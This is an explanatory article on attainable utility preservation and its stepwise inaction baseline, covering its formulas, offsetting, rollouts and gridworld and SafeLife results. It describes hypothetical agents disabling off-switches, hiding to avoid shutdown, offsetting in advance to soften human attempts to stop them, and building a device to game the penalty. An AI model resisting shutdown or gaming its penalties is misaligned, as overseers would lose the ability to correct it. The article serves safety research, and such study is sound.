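# The stepwise inaction baseline in Alex Turner's attainable utility preservation

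## What attainable utility preservation penalises, and compared with what

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for getting an artificial agent to do its task without needless side effects. Alex Turner proposed it in 2018 and then developed it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. The agent earns its usual reward for the task, minus a penalty for each action that changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals. AUP measures this change against what would happen if the agent did nothing at that moment. Turner and his co-authors call this the stepwise inaction baseline because the agent makes the comparison afresh at every step.

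Attainable utility preservation is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Designers specify the task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the agent could take in each situation.

### A reward function with something missing

An agent has no incentive to protect anything its designers left out of its reward function. If a robot earns reward only for carrying a box across a room quickly, it will break a vase in its way. The designers can notice this and correct the reward function, but only after the vase is broken.

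*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes writing reward functions as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function and the agent works out and carries out the behaviour that maximises it. The designers then correct the function for the next round. The aim is for the agent to do well by the correct reward function over the whole game. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does slightly worse in one round. If it wrecks an expensive machine, it does worse in every later round, even once the designers have got the reward right.

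A list of everything the robot must not do would help only if someone could write it in full. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that banning irreversible actions is too strict, because the agent could never break eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. They prefer a penalty that the agent weighs against its task reward. Walking around the vase takes a few seconds, so even a small penalty is enough to protect it, while the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

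AUP doesn't need a list of side effects to avoid, because it assumes that the same damage tends to hinder many different goals. Spilt paint hinders every goal that involves a clean factory floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs the machine's products. The correct goal, whatever it is, is probably among the goals that such damage hinders. So an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to achieve the correct one too.

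Turner and colleagues found that five randomly drawn goals were enough to prevent side effects in gridworlds (tiny simulated worlds made of squares). If the goals were unrelated to one another, it should have taken an enormous number of draws to get one resembling "don't have side effects". But each goal assigned a number to every possible arrangement of a very small board. Pushing a crate into a corner it can't be moved out of rules out a good share of those arrangements, so it would be odd if this left the agent equally able to achieve every random goal. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a factory than about a board, though *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later reported similar behaviour in much larger worlds with a single random goal.

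### From Q-values to the penalty

These models divide time into steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, a full description of its situation, and chooses an action $a$, which leads (perhaps with some randomness) to the next state. One available action is the no-op, written $\varnothing$, in which the agent does nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define their no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The rest of the world can still change during a no-op. For example, a conveyor belt keeps moving.

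A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Turner and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 0.996$. With that value, a reward 250 steps away still counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 250.

The Q-value $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect for goal $R$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues $R$ as well as possible. This is the goal's attainable utility after the action. The agent may never actually pursue $R$, so the Q-value measures how well it would do if it dropped its own task at the next step and pursued $R$ instead.

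Besides the task reward $R$, the designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. These are the "other goals", and the correct goal need not be among them. Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

The penalty for action $a$ is the sum, across the auxiliary goals, of the absolute difference between how well the agent could pursue each goal after $a$ and how well it could do so after doing nothing.

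The raw size of this sum means little, since a designer could have written the auxiliary rewards in units a thousand times larger. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scale:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

That is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now. The reward that the agent actually maximises is then

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,p(s,a), \qquad \text{where } p(s,a) = \text{Penalty}(s,a) \div \text{Scale}(s)$$

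or, aloud, the task reward for the action minus lambda times $p$, the scaled penalty. The designer chooses $\lambda$, which is zero or more, and a higher value makes for a more cautious agent. Turner and colleagues read it loosely as the designer's degree of suspicion that the task reward is wrong. They suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

Suppose the Q-values of two auxiliary goals would be 4 and 6 after some action, and 5 and 5 after the no-op. The first goal has lost 1 and the second has gained 1, so the penalty is 2, because the gain does not cancel the loss. The scale is 5 + 5 = 10. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the gridworld experiments, the deduction is 0.67 × 2/10 = 0.134. An action that earned a task reward of 1 would still be worth 0.866, while one that earned only 0.1 would score lower than doing nothing, at least on that step.

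Doubling all the auxiliary rewards in this example doubles both the penalty and the scale, so the deduction doesn't change. But if adding a constant to the rewards raises every Q-value by 5, the penalty is still 2 while the scale becomes 20, which halves the deduction. This scale also requires positive auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues offer the alternative of dividing by the penalty of some mild reference action, which removes the sensitivity to added constants.

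Dividing by the scale also means that, in most of the gridworlds, the deduction for finishing the task is exactly $\lambda$. The episode ends when the agent reaches its goal square, and it can't pursue anything afterwards, so all the auxiliary Q-values drop to zero and the penalty equals the scale. Finishing the task for a reward of 1 is then worth $1 - \lambda$, which is 0.33 at the default setting. If $\lambda$ is above 1, this value is negative and the agent never finishes.

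An agent can learn the auxiliary Q-values and its own best behaviour at the same time. It computes the penalty from its current estimates of those Q-values and learns how to act from the penalised reward. The penalty shifts as the estimates improve, but Turner and colleagues prove that learning still converges in a finite world, given the usual assumptions about exploration and learning rates.

### The baseline and the deviation measure

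The penalty formula combines a baseline and a deviation measure, which a designer can change independently. Krakovna and colleagues separate the two by writing any such penalty as a deviation of the agent's situation from a baseline. The baseline is the situation used for comparison, and the deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference into a number. In AUP, the baseline enters through the term $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, and the absolute-value bars are part of the deviation measure.

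Researchers have mainly considered three baselines. Imagine a robot that starts work at nine o'clock in a workshop with a clock on the wall. At five past nine it moves a chair, and at ten past it is about to open a window, which will take a minute.

- The **starting state baseline** is the state in which the agent began, $s_0$. For the robot this is the workshop at nine: the clock at nine, the chair in its old place, the window shut.
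- The **initial inaction baseline** is the state that would exist now had the agent done nothing since the start, $s_t^{(0)}$ in the notation of Krakovna and colleagues. The clock stands at eleven minutes past nine, but the chair is in its old place and the window is shut. Turner and colleagues call this baseline simply "inaction".
- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the state that would exist now had the agent behaved exactly as it did up to its last action and done nothing in place of that action, $s_t^{(t-1)}$. The clock stands at eleven minutes past, the chair is where the robot put it, and the window is shut.

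Only the stepwise inaction baseline penalises the robot for the window alone. The starting state baseline also penalises it for the clock's movement, which can give it a reason for interference, or stopping changes caused by others or by nature. The initial inaction baseline penalises the robot for the chair at every step until the chair is back where it was. This can lead to offsetting, where the robot undoes its own work to reduce the penalty.

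The AUP formula makes the stepwise comparison directly, because both Q-values start from the same state $s$. The effects of the agent's past actions are already in $s$, so they drop out of the comparison. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, because the two terms are then identical, whereas under the other baselines a robot that stands still can be penalised. The no-op in the formula lasts only one step, after which both Q-values assume that the agent pursues the auxiliary goal optimally. Accounting for delayed effects therefore requires adding an inaction rollout, a simulated period of doing nothing on both sides of the comparison.

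Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to be arranged in a way that suits the correct goal. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was in good order when the agent arrived. The initial inaction baseline assumes that the processes already running at the start would have kept it in order if left alone. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that these processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. If the agent moves a chair in a workshop, for example, people put it back or work around it, and what they would do next becomes the new baseline. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline partly to allow for such human responses. But if nobody responds, the moved chair still becomes part of the baseline, whether or not it is in the way.

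Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for becoming more able to pursue other goals, as well as for becoming less able. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues devised, averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state and ignores improvements. Turner and colleagues penalise change in both directions so that the agent is also penalised for avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to shut a robot down. Doing nothing would leave its two auxiliary Q-values at 1 and 1, while hiding in the factory would keep them at 5 and 5. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, so it would not discourage the robot from hiding. The absolute differences add up to 8, which is divided by a scale of 2 and multiplied by $\lambda = 0.67$ to give a penalty of 2.68, more than the task is likely to be worth. Preventing this matters because designers who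 cannot switch a robot off cannot correct its reward function either, which ends the repeated game.

### Where the stepwise baseline came from

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) illustrated the stepwise inaction baseline, before it had that name, with a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. The agent first compares doing nothing for three steps with opening the door and then waiting for two. Next, it compares opening the door and waiting for two steps with opening the door, walking across the room and waiting for one. Finally, it compares opening the door, walking across and waiting for one step with the whole plan. The agent therefore receives a separate penalty for each action. Turner wanted this to prevent the agent from offsetting an action after the fact, and to ensure that it will later judge its plan by the standard it uses now.

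The earlier version was more ambitious than the later formula. It used every computable utility function as an auxiliary goal, far too many for any real agent to evaluate. It measured impact in units of the penalty for manufacturing one paperclip, and gave the agent a budget of these units.

Turner posted the piece on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, and a comment on it already called the comparison a "stepwise inaction baseline". The commenter listed this as an important difference from relative reachability, but considered the penalty on gains the biggest one. The commenter worried that this penalty might "cripple" an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. A penalty on gains is the same whether a button that shuts the agent down is a supervisor's signal or just an obstacle.

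Turner and colleagues presented *Conservative Agency* at an AI safety workshop in Macao in August 2019, and a version followed in 2020 as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They replaced the unbounded set of goals with a finite one and the 2018 formalism with ordinary Q-values, and presented the stepwise inaction baseline as their own contribution. Krakovna and colleagues also credit the baseline to Turner and his co-authors in the revised version of their relative reachability paper, and then propose a variant that counts late effects differently.

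## Why compare with inaction at every step: offsetting and interference

The task requires neither interference under the starting state baseline nor offsetting under the initial inaction baseline, and without a penalty the agent would have no reason to do either. Turner and his co-authors introduced the stepwise comparison to remove the incentive for offsetting, and it also removes the incentive for interference.

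### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to show interference. A dish of sushi sits on a conveyor belt that moves one square after every action. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry human eats it. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and it gets there equally fast whether it leaves the sushi alone or knocks it off the belt.

Suppose the penalty compares the present with the starting state. At the start there was a dish of sushi, and the agent could have pursued any goal that involves one. Once the human has eaten it, the agent can no longer pursue those goals. This loss counts towards the agent's penalty even though the agent did nothing to cause it. The agent can avoid the loss by knocking the dish off the belt, which preserves the sushi but leaves the human hungry. Raising $\lambda$ strengthens the incentive to interfere, because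 it increases the penalty for letting the human eat.

Under either inaction baseline, the human eats the sushi on both sides of the comparison, so the meal cancels out and the agent has no reason to prevent it.

Outside a gridworld, many things change without the agent causing them, and an agent that measures its impact against the starting state has a reason to prevent all of those changes. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this field, drops the starting state baseline because such stagnation doesn't seem desirable in the real world.

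### The vase that goes back on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated offsetting with another conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave it off.

A simple example shows why it might not. Suppose the reward for the rescue is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.3, with no discounting or division by a scale. The only auxiliary goal has a value, measured after waiting to the end, of 1 if the vase survives and 0 if it doesn't. The episode runs for ten more steps after the rescue.

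Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent compares its situation with a world in which it never acted and the vase broke, so the auxiliary value in that world is 0. The agent earns 1 and loses 0.3 on the step when it rescues the vase. It loses another 0.3 on each of the next ten steps because the vase is still intact, which brings its total to −2.3. If it instead puts the vase back right after the rescue, the vase breaks, the difference from the baseline disappears, and the total stays at 0.7.

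Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the rescue also incurs a penalty of 0.3, because doing nothing at that moment would have let the vase break. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase safe. The agent does nothing, so there is no difference to penalise and it keeps its 0.7. Putting the vase back would now lower the auxiliary value from 1 to 0, adding another penalty of 0.3.

| What the agent does | Total under initial inaction | Total under stepwise inaction |
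|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and keeps it off the belt | −2.3 | 0.7 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 |

A different $\lambda$ wouldn't help. Under initial inaction, keeping the vase scores $1 - 11\lambda$ and putting it back scores $1 - \lambda$, so putting it back scores higher for every positive $\lambda$. Above $\lambda = 1$, the agent does better by never touching the vase. Under stepwise inaction, keeping the vase scores $1 - \lambda$ and putting it back scores $1 - 2\lambda$, so keeping it is the best choice for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

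The stepwise agent is still penalized 0.3 for saving a vase, even though its designers wanted it to, because the baseline doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. The baseline only ensures that the agent is penalized for an effect once, on the step when it receives the reward for that effect. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent is penalized again on later steps, so, as *Low impact agency* points out, it has a reason to reverse whatever effects it can, even when reversing them does harm.

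Later researchers have chosen the stepwise baseline for the same reasons. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action and receives no penalty for inaction.

### Offsetting afterwards and offsetting in advance

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner called putting the vase back ex post offsetting, because it comes after the effect. In ex ante offsetting, the agent acts beforehand to keep its later penalties small.

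Turner proved a short lemma against the first kind. If $P_k$ is the penalty for the agent's $k$-th action, then whatever the agent does next,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n+1} P_k \;\geq\; \sum_{k=0}^{n} P_k$$

Another action can never reduce the total penalty. Each $P_k$ is a sum of absolute values, so it can't be negative, and adding one either raises the total or leaves it unchanged. Smashing the vase after rescuing it therefore doesn't remove the 0.3 penalty for the rescue.

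The lemma that penalties are never negative doesn't rule out offsetting by itself. Penalties are never negative under the initial inaction baseline either, but the agent still offsets there because standing still incurs a penalty of 0.3 per step. Offsetting stops being worthwhile only when doing nothing also incurs no penalty, which the stepwise baseline guarantees. An agent that has finished its task then has no option with a lower penalty than standing still.

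An agent that still has work to do is different, because something it does now may lower the penalty for what it does later. Suppose the agent in the vase example could build a machine that, at the press of a button, lifts the vase off the belt and sets it back down a moment later. Building the machine doesn't change whether the vase breaks, so the penalty is zero. Pressing the button also has no penalty, because if the agent then waits to the end, the vase is broken, just as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The agent gets its full reward of 1, compared with 0.7 for actually rescuing the vase, even though the vase still breaks. This doesn't contradict the lemma, since the total penalty was zero from the start and never fell.

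In Turner's own example of ex ante offsetting, the agent has a plan that would score well, but it predicts that humans would react to the plan in a way that counts as impact. It can accept the penalty or act in advance to soften the reaction. That is more worrying than a broken vase, because the reaction might be an attempt to stop the agent.

To deal with this, Turner proposed a rule called intent verification. An agent working on its task should only take actions that make the task more attainable than doing nothing would, and actions whose sole purpose is to reduce a penalty don't do that. So before each action, the agent compares the best task score it could still reach after acting with the best it could reach after doing nothing. If acting doesn't give a strictly higher score, the action incurs an extra penalty of 1.01. Task scores in the 2018 version run from 0 to 1, so no plan that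 includes such an action can be worth carrying out.

The rule would penalise building the vase machine, because doing so doesn't raise the agent's attainable score while the agent still has time to lift the vase off by hand. Taken literally, it would also penalise some genuine rescues. If the agent could still save the vase on the next step, saving it now doesn't raise the attainable score either, so the agent would have to wait until the last possible moment. Turner accepted that the rule might be too strict, but thought this better than too lax.

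The rule also works only if actions are small, because a single action such as "go to the store and buy food" could both advance the task and contain a hidden offset. For actions of that size, Turner suggested letting the agent choose only what an agent without a penalty would choose, or something close to it, and having it stop when the plan became too impactful. He left open whether either version would suffice. The formula Turner and his co-authors published in 2019 contains no such rule, so it protects only against ex post offsetting.

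### A new status quo after every action

Turner returned to the choice of baseline in February 2020, in his *Reframing Impact* series of posts. One post, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, argues that each action creates a new status quo, which allows others to respond to the agent.

Suppose that after the rescue a factory worker picks up the vase and fills it with flowers. If the agent had never acted, there would be no vase and no flowers. An agent under the initial inaction baseline could therefore be penalized for the worker's reaction for as long as the flowers remain, which gives it a reason to keep the worker away. So this baseline also has an interference problem. It doesn't penalize the agent for what people would have done anyway, but it can penalize the agent for what they do in response to it. Under the stepwise baseline, the next comparison between acting and doing nothing starts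 from the current situation, which already includes the flowers.

Starting afresh also has a drawback, which Turner noticed in 2018. A planning agent uses penalties only to grade plans it hasn't carried out. Suppose it expects to gain 0.5 by pressing a button, with a penalty of 0.1 for each press. It will never plan more than five presses, but if the presses keep failing, it will keep pressing, because each new plan ignores the penalties for earlier presses. *Towards a New Impact Measure* fixes this by subtracting past penalties from every plan that involves acting, but not from plans that consist only of waiting.

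By 2020 Turner thought the stepwise baseline was "probably just the correct baseline for near-term agents". He saw no perverse incentives in it apart from one odd case with a moving car. This is hard to reconcile with ex ante offsetting, which he had described himself and which the later formula does not prevent. The restriction to near-term agents may explain it, since an agent that can only push things around a small board cannot build a vase machine. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) raises a different objection, that the stepwise comparison also removes the incentive to undo effects that the agent ought to undo.

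### Seven agents in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the baselines with an ablation study, in which researchers change one part of a method at a time to find out what that part does. They used five gridworld levels, each with one side effect to avoid:

- **Options:** the shortest way to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- **Damage:** a human paces back and forth across the agent's path, and the agent can bump into them.
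- **Correction:** an off-switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent should not stop it.

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. The experimenters also kept a score, hidden from the agent, that subtracted 2 from this reward if the agent caused the side effect. An agent that completed the task but caused the side effect therefore scored −1, lower than an agent that did nothing.

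Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals drawn at random. One agent, model-free AUP, learned Q-values for these goals by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and compared each action with a single no-op. Full AUP and its three altered versions used the same Q-values but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. Because these four agents shared Q-values, none had an advantage from a luckier draw of goals. The other two agents were relative reachability, with settings that matched the original work on it, and a standard agent with no penalty.

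| Agent | Baseline | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state AUP | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
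| Inaction AUP | Initial inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Decrease AUP | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

AUP and inaction AUP differ only in their baseline, and their results differ only in Offset. Inaction AUP saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back where it would break. Starting state AUP avoided this failure because the vase was whole when the episode began, but it stopped the pallet in Interference. The failures in Correction have other causes, mainly how far ahead an agent compares and whether it is penalized for gains as well as losses.

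The standard agent passed both Offset and Interference because, without a penalty, it has nothing to gain by putting a vase back or blocking a pallet. These two levels therefore test for harm that the penalty itself introduces. Every agent with a penalty passed the levels with the crate and the pacing human, whatever its baseline, so that protection came from having a penalty at all.

The 2019 study used very small toy levels, and Correction has only about 19 states. Turner and colleagues designed Correction themselves and took the other four levels from work published in 2017 and 2018, in which researchers had built each level around a failure they already had in mind. Passing a level shows that the agent avoided a known failure, but it is weak evidence that the agent would avoid failures nobody has thought of yet.

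### Krakovna and colleagues' comparison

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five levels if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, tried something close to this on their own levels. They combined each of the three baselines with three deviation measures: attainable utility, relative reachability, and the simpler unreachability, which measures how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. For attainable utility and relative reachability, they tested penalties that counted only losses and penalties that counted changes in both directions. They also ran the two reachability-based measures without discounting.

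Their agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, using a perfect model to predict what would have happened after a no-op. For each combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds (separate runs with different random numbers) and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

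On the Sushi level, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because the two routes to the goal were equally good for it and it usually took the harmless one. With the starting state baseline, attainable utility and relative reachability both scored 0, because the agent took the sushi off the belt. Both scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. Unreachability did well even with the starting state baseline, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did and didn't affect its choices.

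On the Vase level, every penalty did well with either the stepwise or the starting state baseline. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back under all the penalties on changes in both directions, including the one that used attainable utility, and under the discounted versions of unreachability and of relative reachability with a penalty on losses only. These penalties scored 0 even at the best of the eight weights, which fits the arithmetic above, where no value of $\lambda$ made the agent keep the vase. Under attainable utility with a penalty on losses only, the agent sometimes kept the vase, probably because the learning had not settled.

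The one real exception was undiscounted relative reachability with a penalty only on losses, which avoided offsetting under the initial inaction baseline. This measure depends on whether the agent can ever reach a given state, however long it takes. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can always put it back, so it has not lost access to any state, receives no penalty, and has nothing to offset. Undiscounted unreachability also avoided offsetting for the same reason.

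A measure that penalizes only irreversible effects can also prevent offsetting without the stepwise baseline, but it ignores every effect that the agent could reverse, even if reversing it would take a very long time. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty meant to cover reversible effects as well needs the stepwise baseline. AUP is such a penalty, because the auxiliary Q-values change even if the agent only moves a crate to a place where fetching it back takes ten steps.

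The two groups wrote their own code and trained their agents differently, so a programming error is unlikely to explain why their results agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence about other environments, because Turner and colleagues borrowed their Offset level from Krakovna's group, and both teams tested an agent with the same vase on the same belt.

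## Late effects and how far ahead the comparison looks

Both Q-values in the AUP formula assume that the agent pursues the auxiliary goal optimally from the next step on, so an effect that the agent could still cause or prevent one step later adds very little to the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still whole and within reach. An agent that wanted it intact could lift it off again, so the attainable utility of that goal has hardly fallen. The agent then waits while the vase breaks. Waiting never incurs a penalty, so the agent's total penalty for breaking the vase is close to zero.

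The initial inaction baseline doesn't have this gap. In its comparison world, the agent never touched the vase, so a difference appears as soon as the real vase breaks. The stepwise baseline starts each comparison from the present, regardless of the agent's earlier actions, which is why it both removes offsetting and misses the breakage.

A theorem in the 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues on complex environments shows how small the penalty can be. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other, with certainty, in at most $k$ steps. Then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

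$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.996$, attainable utility can be as high as 250, but this difference can't exceed 1 for $k = 1$ or about 9.8 for $k = 10$. Turner and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets the agent move a crate that it can easily move back, but the bound holds even if the agent never does.

### The off-switch

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that will shut down for good unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal, $R_{\text{on}}$, gives a reward of 1 in every state except shutdown. They state the Q-values at the first step as

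$$Q_{R_{\text{on}}}(s_1,\text{disable}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad Q_{R_{\text{on}}}(s_1,\varnothing) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.996$, these two values are 250 and 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down.

The value for the no-op looks too low by 1. The agent is still on while it waits, so that step should also earn a reward. At the second step the agent, now pursuing $R_{\text{on}}$, disables the switch and stays on for good. That gives $1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma) = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 again. The published value would be right only if the waiting step earned nothing. Taken literally, the example gives a penalty of zero for disabling the switch, which strengthens the point the example was meant to make. Turner sums this up in *Attainable Utility Preservation* by saying that the two things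 being compared are basically the same, and that when people talk about inaction, they don't mean waiting for a millisecond and then doing the thing anyway.

Model-free AUP, the agent that used the one-step comparison, failed the Correction level, as expected. It left the off-switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. At those values finishing the task was no longer worthwhile, so the agent had no reason to stay on, and the penalty for disabling the switch had little effect on its choice.

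### Waiting on both sides

Turner and colleagues' remedy is an inaction rollout, which uses a model of the world to look further ahead. For each action it considers, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for $n$ steps.
2. It simulates doing nothing for $n + 1$ steps.
3. It works out the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal at the end of each simulation.
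4. It adds up the absolute differences to get the penalty.

In Correction, Turner suggests comparing "disable the switch, then wait four steps" with "wait five steps". The agent is still on at the end of the first simulation, where the attainable utility for $R_{\text{on}}$ is 250, and shut down at the end of the second, where it is 0.

This is enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose $R_{\text{on}}$ is the only auxiliary goal and the scale is still the one-step value of about 250. Disabling the switch then carries a penalty of about $\lambda$, and finishing the task is worth $1 - \lambda$, as before. Ignoring discounting and the small penalties for moving, the whole plan is worth $1 - 2\lambda$. At the default $\lambda$ of 0.67 that is −0.34, so the agent does better by letting itself be shut down. If $\lambda$ were below 0.5, the agent would disable the switch even with a rollout.

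The AUP agent with rollouts passed Correction in the experiments. It never reached its goal square, but no agent can on this level without disabling the switch. Unlike model-free AUP, it could plan ahead, but the one-step penalty is so small here that better planning alone would hardly have kept the agent from disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues found that the length of the rollout made no difference as long as it "allowed for relevant interaction with the environment". That condition is harder to meet outside a gridworld, where designers may not know how long an effect takes to appear. In Correction, they knew that shutdown comes after two steps. A five-step rollout would not detect the effect of an off-switch that takes thirty steps to work.

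Krakovna and colleagues ran the same level with the other two baselines. With initial inaction, penalties on changes in both directions kept the agent from disabling the switch, which fits the result for inaction AUP. With the starting state baseline, the agent left the switch on under all their penalties, and they thought this was probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that their starting state agent disabled the switch. They attributed this to the same problem of delayed effects, since the agent can still disable the switch in the starting state, and that state's attainable utilities already account for this. Neither paper explains why the results differ.

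Success also depends on how a level represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the protection they found under initial inaction disappears in another off-switch level, where an interrupted agent is stuck in place while the episode continues.

### Which later moment to compare

Turner's 2018 version already had a form of rollout, since the agent imagined waiting out the rest of its plan before it compared attainable utilities. Plans ran to the end of an epoch, which Turner suggested might last a hundred years, so most actions had time to take effect. But some effects, such as a temporary improvement the agent makes to itself, fade during the wait. Turner therefore also measured the difference immediately after the action, and used the larger of the two penalties.

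The gridworld agents had a simpler version. They waited until step 9 and compared attainable utilities only there. An action at step 2 therefore had longer to take effect than one at step 7. Krakovna and colleagues objected that a comparison at a single moment misses whatever happens after it. They proposed comparing the two rollouts at every later step and giving later steps less weight. If $V_i(x)$ is the attainable utility of goal $i$ in state $x$, and $x_k$ is the state reached from $x$ after $k$ steps of waiting, the rollout value is

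$$RV_i(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_i(x_k)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty compares the rollout value after the action with the rollout value after the no-op.

The table shows the result of applying each method to an effect that changes attainable utility by 1 while it lasts. In this example, the plan and the gridworld rollout both end eight steps after the action, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 in the discounted sum.

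| Effect of the action | One-step comparison | 2018 version | Gridworld rollout | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins after 3 steps and lasts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Begins after 20 steps and lasts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Begins at once and is gone after 4 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |

The discounted sum has no cut-off, but it gives less weight to later effects. A permanent change that begins after 500 steps would count for less than a hundredth as much as an immediate one. The sum also gives little weight to brief effects, which the 2018 version would have penalised in full.

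In a deterministic world, where waiting in a given state always leads to the same next state $I(x)$, the agent can compute the sum one step at a time:

$$RV_i(x) = (1-\gamma)\,V_i(x) + \gamma\,RV_i(I(x))$$

(The published formula also multiplies the last term by $1-\gamma$, which doesn't agree with the sum.) The off-switch level had shown why rollouts were needed, but it breaks this assumption, so Krakovna and colleagues didn't test their stepwise penalty, and therefore the discounted sum, on it.

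### SafeLife: one step again

A rollout requires a model that can predict what will happen if the agent does nothing, and the agent may not have one in a complicated world. When Turner and colleagues began working in larger worlds in 2020, they went back to comparing one action with one no-op.

They used SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A level has billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can keep spreading for a long time. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells. It can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a neighbouring cell. Depending on the task, it earns reward for making grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the reward but which the agent ought to leave alone.

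Turner and colleagues let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. They did not draw a random reward for each state because, with billions of states, no agent could have learned the resulting goals. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for the auxiliary reward, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty was $\lambda$ times the absolute difference between the two Q-values, with no division by a scale.

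The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with no penalty. For most tasks, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and trained agents on each set with five random seeds. They tested the agents on the same levels.

| Task | What the agent had to do | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
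| append-still-easy | Make grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | Make grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, though only by a quarter on one of them. The higher rewards are odd, since a penalty should hinder the task if it has any effect. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning, because AUP also learned faster than PPO once the penalty took effect.

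One step may have been enough because of the kind of damage SafeLife allows. If the agent wrecks a delicate green pattern, it can't easily rebuild it on the next step, so the loss shows up at once in any Q-value that depends on the pattern. Disabling an off-switch is different, because the agent can put it off for a step without losing anything. None of these four tasks included an off-switch, so the results don't show that the one-step comparison no longer fails in that case.

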